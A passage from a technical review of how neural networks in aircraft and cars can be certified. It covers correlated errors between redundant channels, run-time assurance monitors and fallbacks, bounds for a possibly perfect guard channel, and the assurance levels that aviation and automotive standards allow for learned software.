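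These were small networks on simple tasks, but more recent work has measured overlap in larger systems. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a network that uses only cameras with one that uses only lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It recorded whether each network detected each of 187,544 objects in a public driving dataset. The last column below, calculated from the paper's results, shows how many objects both networks would have missed if their misses had been independent at each distance.

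| Distance | Camera network misses | Lidar network misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Within 10 metres, the lidar network also missed 28% of the objects that the camera network missed, and the camera network also missed 33% of those the lidar network missed. Both figures are slightly above the railway limit of 27%. The comparison is loose, because the driving data include many partly hidden objects and the miss rates are far above 4%. But this pair had different sensors as well as different networks, whereas all the channels on the train use cameras.

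The results also show that neither network detected about 82% of pedestrians who were far away and reflected few laser points. The networks complemented each other better on some other objects. For example, 17% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera network, and 24% of trucks only by the lidar network.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator and examined all 21 possible pairs. The pair with the least overlap made the same error in about 7% of cases, and the pair with the most in about 16%. Even 7% is more than would be expected if the errors were independent, which is at most about 4% given the total number of errors those two detectors made. Detectors from the same family tended to share more errors than detectors with different structures.

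In another of Nagao and Machida's experiments, adding a second detector to the same camera helped more than adding a second camera to the same detector. The share of errors in common was 10% with a different detector and 16% with a second camera 30 cm to one side. The comparison is a little unfair to the second camera, because they judged it by the objects visible from the first.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar pattern in 17 models that answer questions about images. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the models were worth fewer than three independent voters. Improving the models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate language models were more strongly correlated.

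Every pair in these studies consists of two trained models. A network and a hand-written algorithm might share fewer errors, because the algorithm depends less on patterns in a training set. But they might share more errors than two good networks would if the algorithm is so crude that it misses most difficult objects. The railway study assumes independence for a mixed pair without measuring it, and results for pairs of trained models are only a rough guide to mixed pairs.

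### Extending the analysis to performance limits

BMW has used an approach related to Sari and Reuss's proposed extension of dependent failure analysis. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind the company's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

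Werling and colleagues begin with an example in which three sensors, assumed to fail independently, watch for pedestrians. The car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the limited sample, they estimate miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, and the estimated probability of this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Testing the whole system directly would take about 100,000 encounters to support that figure, so assuming independence reduces the number of encounters needed by 99%. But if some shared difficulty made two sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate.

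Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar software sometimes struggles to tell a stationary object from the background, so both may miss a stopped car. Using different sensors can reduce the influence of such shared factors but, in their view, cannot remove it completely. They therefore estimate each sensor's performance separately for particular scenarios, such as a stationary object ahead, so that good results on moving cars do not hide a shared weakness on stopped ones.

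To find other shared factors, specialists list conditions that might affect each sensor, such as rain, speed or the angle of the other vehicle, and vary them in planned experiments on a test track. Changing one condition at a time can miss combinations that matter. In a simulated example with about 100 runs, that approach failed to detect the effect of the other vehicle's angle, while testing every combination of four conditions did.

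The results go into a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities influence which others, with a probability model for each. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that such a network can show fog or distance as one cause that affects two channels, whereas a traditional fault tree treats its basic events as independent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) applies the same principle to test targets, allowing manufacturers to set a separate target for each channel only if they have ruled out shared weaknesses or included them in the statistical model.

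This approach can deal only with the factors that the specialists thought to include. Werling and colleagues have a useful rule for choosing them, which is to keep a factor with only a weak effect on each channel if it affects several at once. An engineer who examined each channel separately would probably discard such a factor.

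## Can conventional logic guard a neural network at the higher level?

Conventional logic can guard a neural network if engineers can write down in advance which outputs are safe and check them with instruments they trust. They can often do this for control tasks such as steering or braking. Perception tasks, such as spotting a vehicle in a camera image, are much harder because a monitor would have to interpret the scene itself to check the network's output. In aviation, the usual proposal is to pair a level C network with a simple level A monitor, and often a level A backup.

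### Monitors and backups

Suppose a network controls an aircraft's speed as it taxis towards a runway that other aircraft are using. The aircraft has to stop at the holding line, which is painted where aircraft wait for permission to enter. A monitor could cut off the network's commands if the aircraft approached too fast, but then nothing would apply the brakes. A backup could apply them, but something would have to trigger it, so designers often use both a monitor and a backup.

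*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) compares eight ways to arrange such parts around a network. The paper is by Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues at BAE Systems, the University of York and NASA's Ames Research Center.

| Pattern | How it works | Main difficulty with a network |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The network does the whole job | It must meet the full level of the function |
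| Monitor | A monitor blocks bad outputs | Blocking them leaves the aircraft without the function |
| Backup | Another channel takes over when the network reports a failure | Networks have little ability to detect their own errors |
| Monitor and backup | The monitor switches to the backup | The monitor must recognise bad outputs or unsuitable inputs |
| Run-time assurance | A monitor with trusted inputs switches to an assured fallback | Nobody can list every surprising input in advance |
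| Value overriding | A worst-case value replaces any output the network marks as uncertain | A network can be confident and wrong |
| Function modification | A conventional program adjusts each output, for example by enlarging the box around a detected object | It cannot draw a box around an object the network missed |
| Input partitioning | The network and a conventional channel handle different inputs | Neither channel protects against errors in the other |

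With a network as the main channel, designers would give it level C and the backup level A. This goes against Beland's advice that the higher level should generally go to the more available member, which here is the network because it would be in control most of the time. This arrangement can still be sound if the level A parts monitor the network constantly and can take over at any moment.

### Run-time assurance step by step

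Run-time assurance means checking an untrusted program while it operates, and switching to a trusted one before an error can do harm. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a contractor study for NASA, set out how to design such a system:

1. The engineers choose trusted inputs for the monitor. In the taxiing example, these are the aircraft's speed and its distance from the holding line.
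2. They define a safe region that the aircraft must never leave, with a margin for measurement errors.
3. They build an assured fallback and work out how long it needs to bring the aircraft to a stable, safe state. Here the fallback is a conventional brake controller that stops the aircraft.
4. They write a switching rule that leaves enough time for this recovery, whatever the network does before the monitor's next check.

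Peterson and colleagues divide the safe states into three nested regions. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second (about 20 knots) and the fallback can slow it by 2 metres per second every second.

| Region | What it means | Smallest distance from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | The aircraft is safe at this moment | 5 m |
| Type II | If the fallback takes over now, the aircraft will stay in the Type I region | 35 m |
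| Type III | Whatever the network does before the next check, the aircraft will still be in the Type II region | 51 m |

The first figure is the safety margin. The second is the sum of the 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 m the aircraft needs to stop, the 5 m it rolls during the half-second before the brakes act, and the 5 m margin.

For the third figure, suppose the monitor checks once a second and the engines can add at most 1 metre per second in that time. In the worst case, the network commands full power just after a check. By the next check, the aircraft has travelled 10.5 m and sped up from 10 to 11 metres per second. It then needs 5.5 m for the brake delay, 30.25 m to stop and the 5 m margin. The total is 51.25 m, so the monitor must switch to the fallback if a check finds the aircraft any closer than that at 10 metres per second. With ten checks a second, the distance would fall to about 37 m,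 and the network could stay in control for longer.

The method's main attraction is that engineers can build the monitor without knowing how the network works or why it outputs a particular speed. The monitor needs only a few lines of arithmetic, which they could plausibly develop to level A. But the arithmetic gives no protection if the distance measurement is wrong.

Regulators would treat the brake controller as the primary system, even though the network does nearly all the driving. Peterson and colleagues cite FAA guidance on an aircraft that normally uses electronic brakes because they perform better. The mechanical backup brakes are still the primary system for certification because they meet all the requirements.

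Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation, and cite an automatic system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. They are much less confident about using it with a neural network.

### Three conditions for a level C network

If the monitor, the switch and the fallback are all at level A, Fenn and colleagues set three conditions under current aviation practice:

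- The network must reach at least level C, and the manufacturer can take credit for the architecture only once.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network, in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network may make the monitor fail.

They think the third condition may be achievable in principle, because engineers already know how to isolate one program from another. The monitor could run on its own processor with its own power supply. They are unsure whether a network can meet the other two conditions.

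The first condition depends partly on whether a network can reach level C. The limit on credit works like ARP4754A's limit on repeated splits. If the network's system already has level C because an independent system has level A, adding a monitor cannot lower the network's level to D.

The functional failure sets explain the second condition. If the monitor can detect an error, the error causes harm only when the monitor also fails, so the network and the monitor form a set with two members. If the monitor cannot detect the error, the network can cause the harm alone. It is then a set with one member and needs level A if the failure condition is catastrophic. Level C is therefore not justified if there is even one kind of catastrophic error that the monitor cannot detect, even if it catches every other kind.

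Engineers could try to detect inputs unlike the training data instead of bad outputs. Fenn and colleagues point out that many such detectors are themselves learned, so they raise the same certification problem as the network. A conventional check could test whether the aircraft is within its intended operating conditions, but only if somebody can define those conditions completely. Neither method reliably catches an ordinary-looking input that the network gets wrong.

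A third option is to give the monitor a separate sensor to detect conditions known to degrade the network, such as poor light. This could help with known weaknesses if engineers understand them well enough to support a level A monitor.

If the monitor uses data cleaned up by the network's own software, that software needs the same assurance level as the monitor, because an error in it could mislead both the monitor and the network. A sudden switch from the network to the fallback may also be dangerous if their commands differ sharply.

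### An automatic landing function

Peterson and colleagues applied run-time assurance to an imaginary electric air taxi based on a reference design from Uber. It carries a pilot and four passengers, and takes off and lands vertically. The automatic landing function plans a path to the landing site, avoids obstacles and commands the aircraft's speed. This function is not a neural network, but the monitor would treat one the same way.

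The table shows the levels the study gave to the main pieces of software.

| Software | Ordinary approach | Run-time assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | C | D |
| Basic flight control | C | C |
| Run-time monitor | Not needed | C |
| Operating system, input and output processing | C | C |

The highest level is only C because the study followed US standards for small aircraft, which are less demanding than ARP4754A. European rules require level A for aircraft of this kind that fly commercially or over congested areas. Peterson and colleagues say that the landing software could have any level under run-time assurance, and they tentatively chose D. Under ARP4754A's table, the software would need at least level C if its errors could contribute to a catastrophe.

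The fallback returns control to the pilot, with simpler computer assistance, rather than landing the aircraft automatically. According to the study, this is reasonable because the first operators would employ highly trained pilots. If operators later hired pilots with little training, this fallback might no longer be safe, and the advanced software might have to be certified as the primary system.

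Run-time assurance reduced the number of software assurance activities from 880 to 848, a drop of less than 4%. The ordinary design has 16 pieces of software with 55 activities each. In the design with run-time assurance, 15 pieces still have 55 activities, and the landing software has 23. The monitor adds no work overall, because its 55 activities replace those for a second copy of the landing software, which the ordinary design uses for cross-checking. The reduction of 32 comes entirely from the landing software's lower assurance level. For a version that meets stricter certification criteria, the count falls from 1,024 to 983.

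The larger benefit comes when the manufacturer improves the landing software, because it does not have to check the monitor again. The study estimates that an update might need up to seven times fewer activities, which could matter a great deal for a network that developers retrain often.

But the activity counts leave out the effort needed to work out the three regions, which Peterson and colleagues found would be substantial. They recommended further research on how to show that the boundaries are correct. They also left certification of the obstacle sensors and their software outside the study. The monitor needs trusted information about obstacles, so they assumed a solution to what may be the hardest part of an automatic landing in a city.

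### A collision-avoidance network with a safety net

A network paired with a conventional channel does not always qualify for a lower level. Fenn and colleagues examine a hybrid version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which Damour and colleagues proposed in 2021. Several neural networks give the avoidance advice for most encounters. A conventional lookup table, which stores the advice for each situation, handles the encounters in which the networks performed poorly during development. A checking program sends each encounter to the right channel.

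The table is called a safety net, but it handles only the encounters that the networks do not. If the networks handle 95% of encounters and the table handles the other 5%, nothing corrects a network that gives wrong advice in one of its own encounters. The network therefore forms a functional failure set by itself and needs the full assurance level of the collision-avoidance function. The table needs the same level for its share of the encounters, and so does the checking program, because it could send an encounter to the wrong channel. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the hybrid is in effect a single-channel design, with no reduction in the network's assurance level.

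Designers could instead run a complete table beside the networks and compare every answer. That might justify a lower assurance level for the networks, but it would defeat their purpose, which is to save memory and power. A complete table at the full level could also do the job without the networks.

The hybrid's safety case relies on mathematical proof instead. Damour and colleagues used formal verification, which proves properties of a program for every input in a given range, to show that the networks agree with the table wherever the hybrid uses them. The proof is possible because the table already contains the right answers. No such table exists for camera images, and Fenn and colleagues expect a similar proof to be difficult for perception.

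### A guard that may be perfect

Two channels can fail together on inputs that are hard for both, but they can avoid this problem if one channel is simple enough to contain no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, prove a limit on how often such a pair can fail.

Littlewood's work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain in the early 1990s prompted the idea. Either of two systems could shut down the reactor. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to believe it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The second was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably have claimed that it had no design faults.

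Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never fail, however long it operated. This is a claim about design faults, and they leave random hardware faults to a separate calculation. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is not perfect. The proof has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails.
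2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A fails.
3. Whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. Knowing that A has failed on this demand therefore does not change the probability that B is imperfect.
4. The probability that the system fails on a random demand is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

This result holds even if hard inputs make an imperfect B fail whenever A does, because the second step already assumes this.

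If a network fails on 1 demand in 100 and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its guard is imperfect, the limit is:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

This is 1 failure in 100,000 demands. If we knew only that the guard fails on 1 demand in 1,000, all its failures might coincide with the network's, and the pair could fail as often as 1 demand in 1,000. A 0.001 chance that the guard is imperfect can therefore support a failure rate for the pair up to 100 times lower than a 0.001 chance that the guard fails on a given demand.

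As with the brake computers, the result is an average. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the guard is perfect and the pair never fails, but in the remaining case the pair could fail on 1 demand in 100.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel can bring the system to a safe state alone, and very little equipment connects them.
- The guard's safety rule is the right one. Perfect software that enforces the wrong rule does not count as perfect.
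- The assessors' estimates of p_A and p_B are independent. In practice, a failure of the network in testing might make them doubt the requirements for both channels.

To deal with shared doubts, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that such a fault always makes the system fail. The limit becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which in the example doubles the limit to 2 in 100,000. Improving either channel could then at most halve the limit.

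The network's 0.01 is fairly easy to test. About 300 representative demands without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than 1 in 100. The guard's 0.001 is a judgement based on its simplicity, testing and formal proofs. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience of estimating them. If the guard ever fails a test during its final assessment, engineers can no longer claim it is perfect and must replace it.

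Later researchers have tried to make these judgements more rigorous. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) give a rule for assessors whose beliefs about the two channels are linked, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If assessors are 95% confident in a failure probability of 0.01 for the network and 90% confident in 0.001 for the guard, they can be at least 85% confident in the product, 0.00001. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, consider a "quasi-perfect" guard and find that linked beliefs are still a difficulty. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* uses the operating records of similar systems as evidence.

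### When the monitor is the problem

A control network works continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby use failure rates for monitored systems. If a network gives an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours and its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, unsafe commands get through at most once in a million hours on average. Failures of anything the two share, such as a sensor, add to this rate.

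The monitor can also raise a false alarm, and the network cannot prevent that. Where a false alarm would be dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of the monitor having a flaw that could cause one may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. This could be relaxed to about 10⁻³ if testing shows that even a flawed monitor would rarely raise false alarms.

Two Airbus incidents show how a monitor can fail. In February 2005, two engines of an A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the active one could not send its commands. A separate device measured the fuel and could warn the crew, but the aircraft's systems discarded its warning unless both computers had failed. The designers had probably added this rule to prevent false alarms. It let a fault in the pump computers block the monitor's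 warning, which Fenn and colleagues' third condition forbids.

In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received roll rates above 40 degrees per second, treated them as impossible and reset the electronics. The monitor had applied its rule correctly, but the roll rates were real and the rule was a poor way to recognise faulty data.

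Littlewood and Rushby refuse to call a rule of this kind perfect or imperfect, because it is a model of the outside world and may fit some situations better than others. Engineers therefore have to estimate how often the rule is wrong. Multiplying by p_B accounts only for mistakes in implementing it.

### Why perception is harder to guard

For a control task, the rule that a monitor checks can closely match the danger. The taxiing aircraft must not cross the holding line, and the monitor can check this with little more than a trusted measurement of the aircraft's speed and position.

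Suppose the network has to report vehicles on the taxiway. Checking its output against a permitted range can't reveal a mistaken report of "clear", because "clear" is usually the right answer. The monitor has to detect vehicles itself, which is the network's own task. Fenn and colleagues cite an objection by Jha and colleagues that the main system's perception will surely be better than the monitor's.

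One possible answer is to give the monitor an easier question. An earlier design called Perception Simplex leaves the network to identify objects and plan the route, while a conventional program checks lidar measurements for anything solid ahead. If the network has missed an obstacle, the program stops the car. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that the program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies:

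y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, the program would be certain to detect a half-metre obstacle only within 30 m. The car must therefore always travel slowly enough to stop within that distance.

This makes part of perception resemble a control task, but the program cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops the car for harmless objects. Synergistic Simplex reduces unnecessary stops by letting the safety program use the lane markings that the learned system detects. The car still brakes for obstacles in its own lane, but only releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores those further away.

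Safety designs normally forbid a guard to rely on the system it guards. Bansal and colleagues allow it under an independence condition. In a diagram of the functions and the information that flows between them, the guard may use a function only if no path connects it to the obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition in their design. They prove that the guard loses its protection if it uses a function that feeds the obstacle detector, since one error in that function could cause errors in both. They also exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

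They tested the designs in a driving simulator by making the learned system miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each combination.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | None | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | None | 7 of 10 |

Synergistic Simplex can also send the obstacle's position back to the learned system so that the system can plan another route. In a separate simulator, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs in which the obstacle was in the car's lane.

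These gains are useful, but the proof assumes that obstacles are not moving towards the car, that no sensor fails and that lane detection is correct. The independence condition also does not guarantee that lane detection and obstacle detection fail independently. Both use the same sensor data, so low sun could make the learned system miss an obstacle and misplace the lane at the same time. The guard might then ignore an obstacle that Perception Simplex would have stopped for. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design is riskier when both functions fail, but their guarantee excludes this case.

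The guard's use of the lane markings can also change the required levels. If both detectors fail, the car may hit the obstacle even though the guard's own software is correct, so the two learned functions form a new functional failure set. Under ARP4754A's table for a catastrophic failure condition, they would need levels A and C, or B and B, and have to be independent. Bansal and colleagues could reply that a lane error is dangerous anyway, because the car might drift into oncoming traffic. In that case, lane detection would already need level A without the guard.

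Even without borrowed information, the limit of p_A × p_B does not apply to the whole of a perception task. Suppose the network on the taxiing aircraft misses 1% of vehicles, and the lidar program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If every vehicle were tall enough for a perfect program to be certain of detecting it, the pair would miss at most 1 in 100,000. But if one-fifth of the vehicles the network misses are low trailers, too far away for the lidar program to detect in time, the pair misses 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 of vehicles, or 1 in 500, even if the program is perfect. That is 200 times the limit, and developing the program more carefully would not lower the miss rate.

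## What assurance level can the neural network itself reach?

Aviation regulators are so far willing to consider neural networks at levels C and D, but not at A or B. Level C is the minimum in ARP4754A's allocation table for a network that shares a function whose failure would be catastrophic with a level A partner. However, engineers have shown in detail how a network could meet the existing software objectives only at level D. Reaching level C depends on new objectives for machine learning, and the standard that will contain them is still a draft.

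If a network can reach only level C, it cannot be one of the two level B channels that the table allows for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, so its conventional partner has to reach level A. For a hazardous failure condition, the network could have level C beside another level C channel, or level D beside a level B channel. Alone, it could perform only functions whose failure would be major or less serious.

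### What level C adds to level D

At level D, developers can test the program against its high-level requirements alone, with almost no examination of its internals. Level C adds 36 objectives, and to meet them developers must also show how the program's internals produce the right behaviour.

A high-level requirement for the network on the taxiing aircraft might be to report at least 99% of vehicles within 100 metres in daylight. Developers can test this with a large set of images. At Level C, they must also write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. For the conventional channel, one might be "report a vehicle if a bright patch is more than 40 pixels wide". An engineer can see how this serves the high-level requirement and can write a test for it. The nearest equivalent in a network is its list of weights, and nobody can tell which weights detect baggage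 trailers.

The main obstacles are traceability, test coverage and checking the trained model, according to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022). The table applies the paper's analysis to the main objectives that level C adds.

| Level C objective | Can a trained network meet it? |
|---|---|
| Write low-level requirements | Yes, if the trained network itself counts as the requirements |
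| Trace them to the high-level requirements | No, because nobody can link individual weights to particular functions |
| Check that they are accurate and consistent | Not by human review, although tests on data can help |
| Show that the code complies with them | Probably, by comparing the code's outputs with the trained network's |
| Show that the tests cover all of them | No, because nobody can say which weights a given test checks |
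| Run every statement in the code | Yes, but one image may be enough, so this shows very little |

### The work on level D

Dmitriev and colleagues asked whether developers could certify a simple network without waiting for new standards. They considered only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and assumed developers would handle the surrounding conventional software in the usual way.

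Dmitriev and colleagues' most important assumption is that engineers train the network during system development, then give the finished model to the software developers as low-level requirements. The industry already does something similar when developers write or generate code from graphical models of control systems. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so it does not matter that nobody can trace the weights. On these assumptions, they found that developers could achieve every applicable level D objective for systems, hardware and software.

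The result depends on how the developers classify the weights, even though the weights are the same either way. If the developers had stored them in a parameter data file, as an aircraft can store configuration settings, one level D objective would have required them to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they exclude such files. Their approach follows the standard, but it succeeds because level D does not require anyone to look inside the program, and it gives no method for doing so at level C. They left the higher levels for future work.

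*Runway Sign Classifier* later aimed for level C for an airport sign reader by using two dissimilar networks. ARP4754A's table allows this for a major failure condition, where two independent members can each have level D. This approach would not help in a catastrophic function, where each network would itself need level C.

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, also limited their work to level D. They designed a certification method that developers could partly automate and repeat while the network was in service, and tried it on a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. Reviewers and automatic checks score the development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management, and a weighted sum of these scores gives a total out of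 100. At least 80 counts as "strong assurance", and anything below 60 is insufficient.

The trial found that the network's performance fell when images were noisy, that some of the training data lacked details of lighting or weather, and that users found the network's decisions hard to interpret in fast-changing scenes. But a weighted sum can hide a serious weakness. If the four processes had equal weights, a project with 20 points for verification and 100 for each of the others would total 80 and be rated "strong assurance". DO-178C does not let developers offset a missed objective in this way. The score may be useful for tracking a network over time, but it does not show that the network has met level D, let alone level C.

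### New objectives for learned software

Regulators and industry are trying to reach level C with what they call learning assurance. EASA describes this as an extension of development assurance to errors in the learning process. The network must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, including on inputs it has never seen. For the taxiing aircraft, the work would go roughly as follows:

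1. The engineers define the conditions in which the network must work, such as daylight, dry taxiways and speeds below 20 knots. EASA calls these the operational design domain.
2. They collect images that represent all these conditions, check the labels and set some images aside for the final test.
3. They train the network and keep records that link each version to its data and training runs.
4. They test it on the images they set aside, estimate how well it will perform on new ones, and check that small disturbances do not change its answers.
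5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse. DO-178C applies to the resulting code.

Developers trace the network to its training data instead of tracing each weight to a requirement, and they show that the data cover the operating conditions. These steps replace objectives that a network cannot meet, and they serve a similar purpose.

This exchange is reasonable but unequal. Low-level requirements let a reviewer find a mistake by reading, before any test triggers it, but nobody can read a network this way. If the engineers forgot that trailers use the taxiway, the training and test images could both omit trailers, and every later step could still succeed.

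### The positions of the standards bodies and regulators

None of the three main efforts offers a route to level A or B at present.

| Body | Status in late 2026 | Levels | Credit for architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and EUROCAE | Draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324 | C and D | Existing system-level methods largely still apply |
| EASA | Guidance, with binding rules still in preparation | C and D | No reduction for parts inside an AI constituent |
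| FAA | Case-by-case agreements | D in its first project | No relief for the network in that project |

SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the first aviation standard for machine learning. The standard's first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is left for a second issue. The committee had about 1,800 comments to resolve after SAE's first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

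The presentation rules out using the standard if the hazard assessment leads to anything above "IDAL C". This limit probably applies to the network and not to the whole function, because an IDAL is assigned to an item. If so, a catastrophic function could still use a level C network beside a conventional channel at level A. A stricter reading would exclude every catastrophic function, even when the network has a level A partner.

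EASA said in its March 2024 concept paper that it would not initially accept applications whose AI constituents contain anything at level A or B. An AI constituent is the network plus the hardware and software that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. For networks that learn from unlabelled data, the highest level EASA would accept is D. Its reasons are limited experience in service and a lack of accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

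The same paper adds that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". The level a network needs depends on how EASA applies this sentence. On a narrow reading, engineers may not use a check inside the same constituent to justify lowering the network's level, but they could still give the whole constituent level C if a conventional channel outside it has level A. On a broad reading, they could not use any other channel to justify a lower level. A network in a catastrophic function would then need level A, and EASA would not accept a network at that level.

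*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) interprets the rule to mean that the network must meet the full rigour of its assigned level, and cannot have a lower one simply because it is part of a larger system. But the assigned level may already reflect the architecture, so this does not quite settle the question. The word "within" favours the narrow reading, but a manufacturer would need EASA's agreement before relying on it.

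EASA encourages manufacturers to add a monitor and a conventional backup to reduce the risk that remains when developers cannot fully meet the objectives on learning assurance or on explaining the network's outputs. These additions cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment. A conventional channel can therefore compensate for some missing evidence about a network, whether or not it can lower the network's assurance level.

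On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, says that a system that makes flying safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one. The reduction would be based on the safety benefit rather than on independence, and would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions.

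Binding rules are further away. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had still not responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

**The FAA** prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. A manufacturer with a new kind of system agrees with the agency on how to show compliance, and the agency records the method in an "issue paper". The FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with less critical uses, such as level D functions that only advise the pilot, and initially limits approvals to networks that do not learn in service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report published in June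 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Networks approved so far

The clearest case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It has level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, explain that the company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how Collins can show compliance for several types of equipment. This is an agreement on the method and does not approve a finished product.

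The network is also an unusually easy case. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs too much computing power, so engineers can presumably run the algorithm on the ground to find the right answer for any input. The network that watches for vehicles has no such reference, only images that people have labelled.

PilotEye, a camera system that uses a neural network to detect objects from the cockpit, is closer to the taxiing example. Its Swiss developer, Daedalean, expected certification by the end of 2024 or early 2025, as Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*. At the 2025 Paris Airshow, Scerri was still asking Daedalean how it would certify its tools. Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur replied that the company had developed a method with EASA and the FAA.

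Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025. No network appears to have a published approval at level C, so whether one can reach the minimum for a catastrophic function remains untested in practice.

### Learned elements in cars

A carmaker has to show what level the network can reach if the network must meet part of the requirement, for example at B(D) beside a conventional channel at B(D). It can avoid this by assigning the network QM and developing the conventional channel to ASIL D.

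The obstacles for the network are then much the same as in aviation. For ASIL B software, ISO 26262 highly recommends that tests run every statement and every branch of the code, and a few images could be enough to run most of them. Under the standard, engineers should also trace requirements through the design to the code.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills some of the gaps. It covers errors by a network that works as designed, as well as development errors and random hardware faults. Engineers derive safety requirements for the network from those for the vehicle. In the emergency braking example, a requirement might limit how often the network mistakes a shadow for a lorry. Engineers also manage the data through its own life cycle, look for causes of poor performance, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the network is safe enough.

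ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. It gives a manufacturer a structure for the safety argument, but the manufacturer still has to justify the acceptable error rate and show that the data support it. Following the specification does not by itself raise a network from QM to ASIL B.

ISO and IEC, the international body for electrical standards, took a broader approach in their 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

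- Class I: developers can use existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify other methods that provide the necessary properties.
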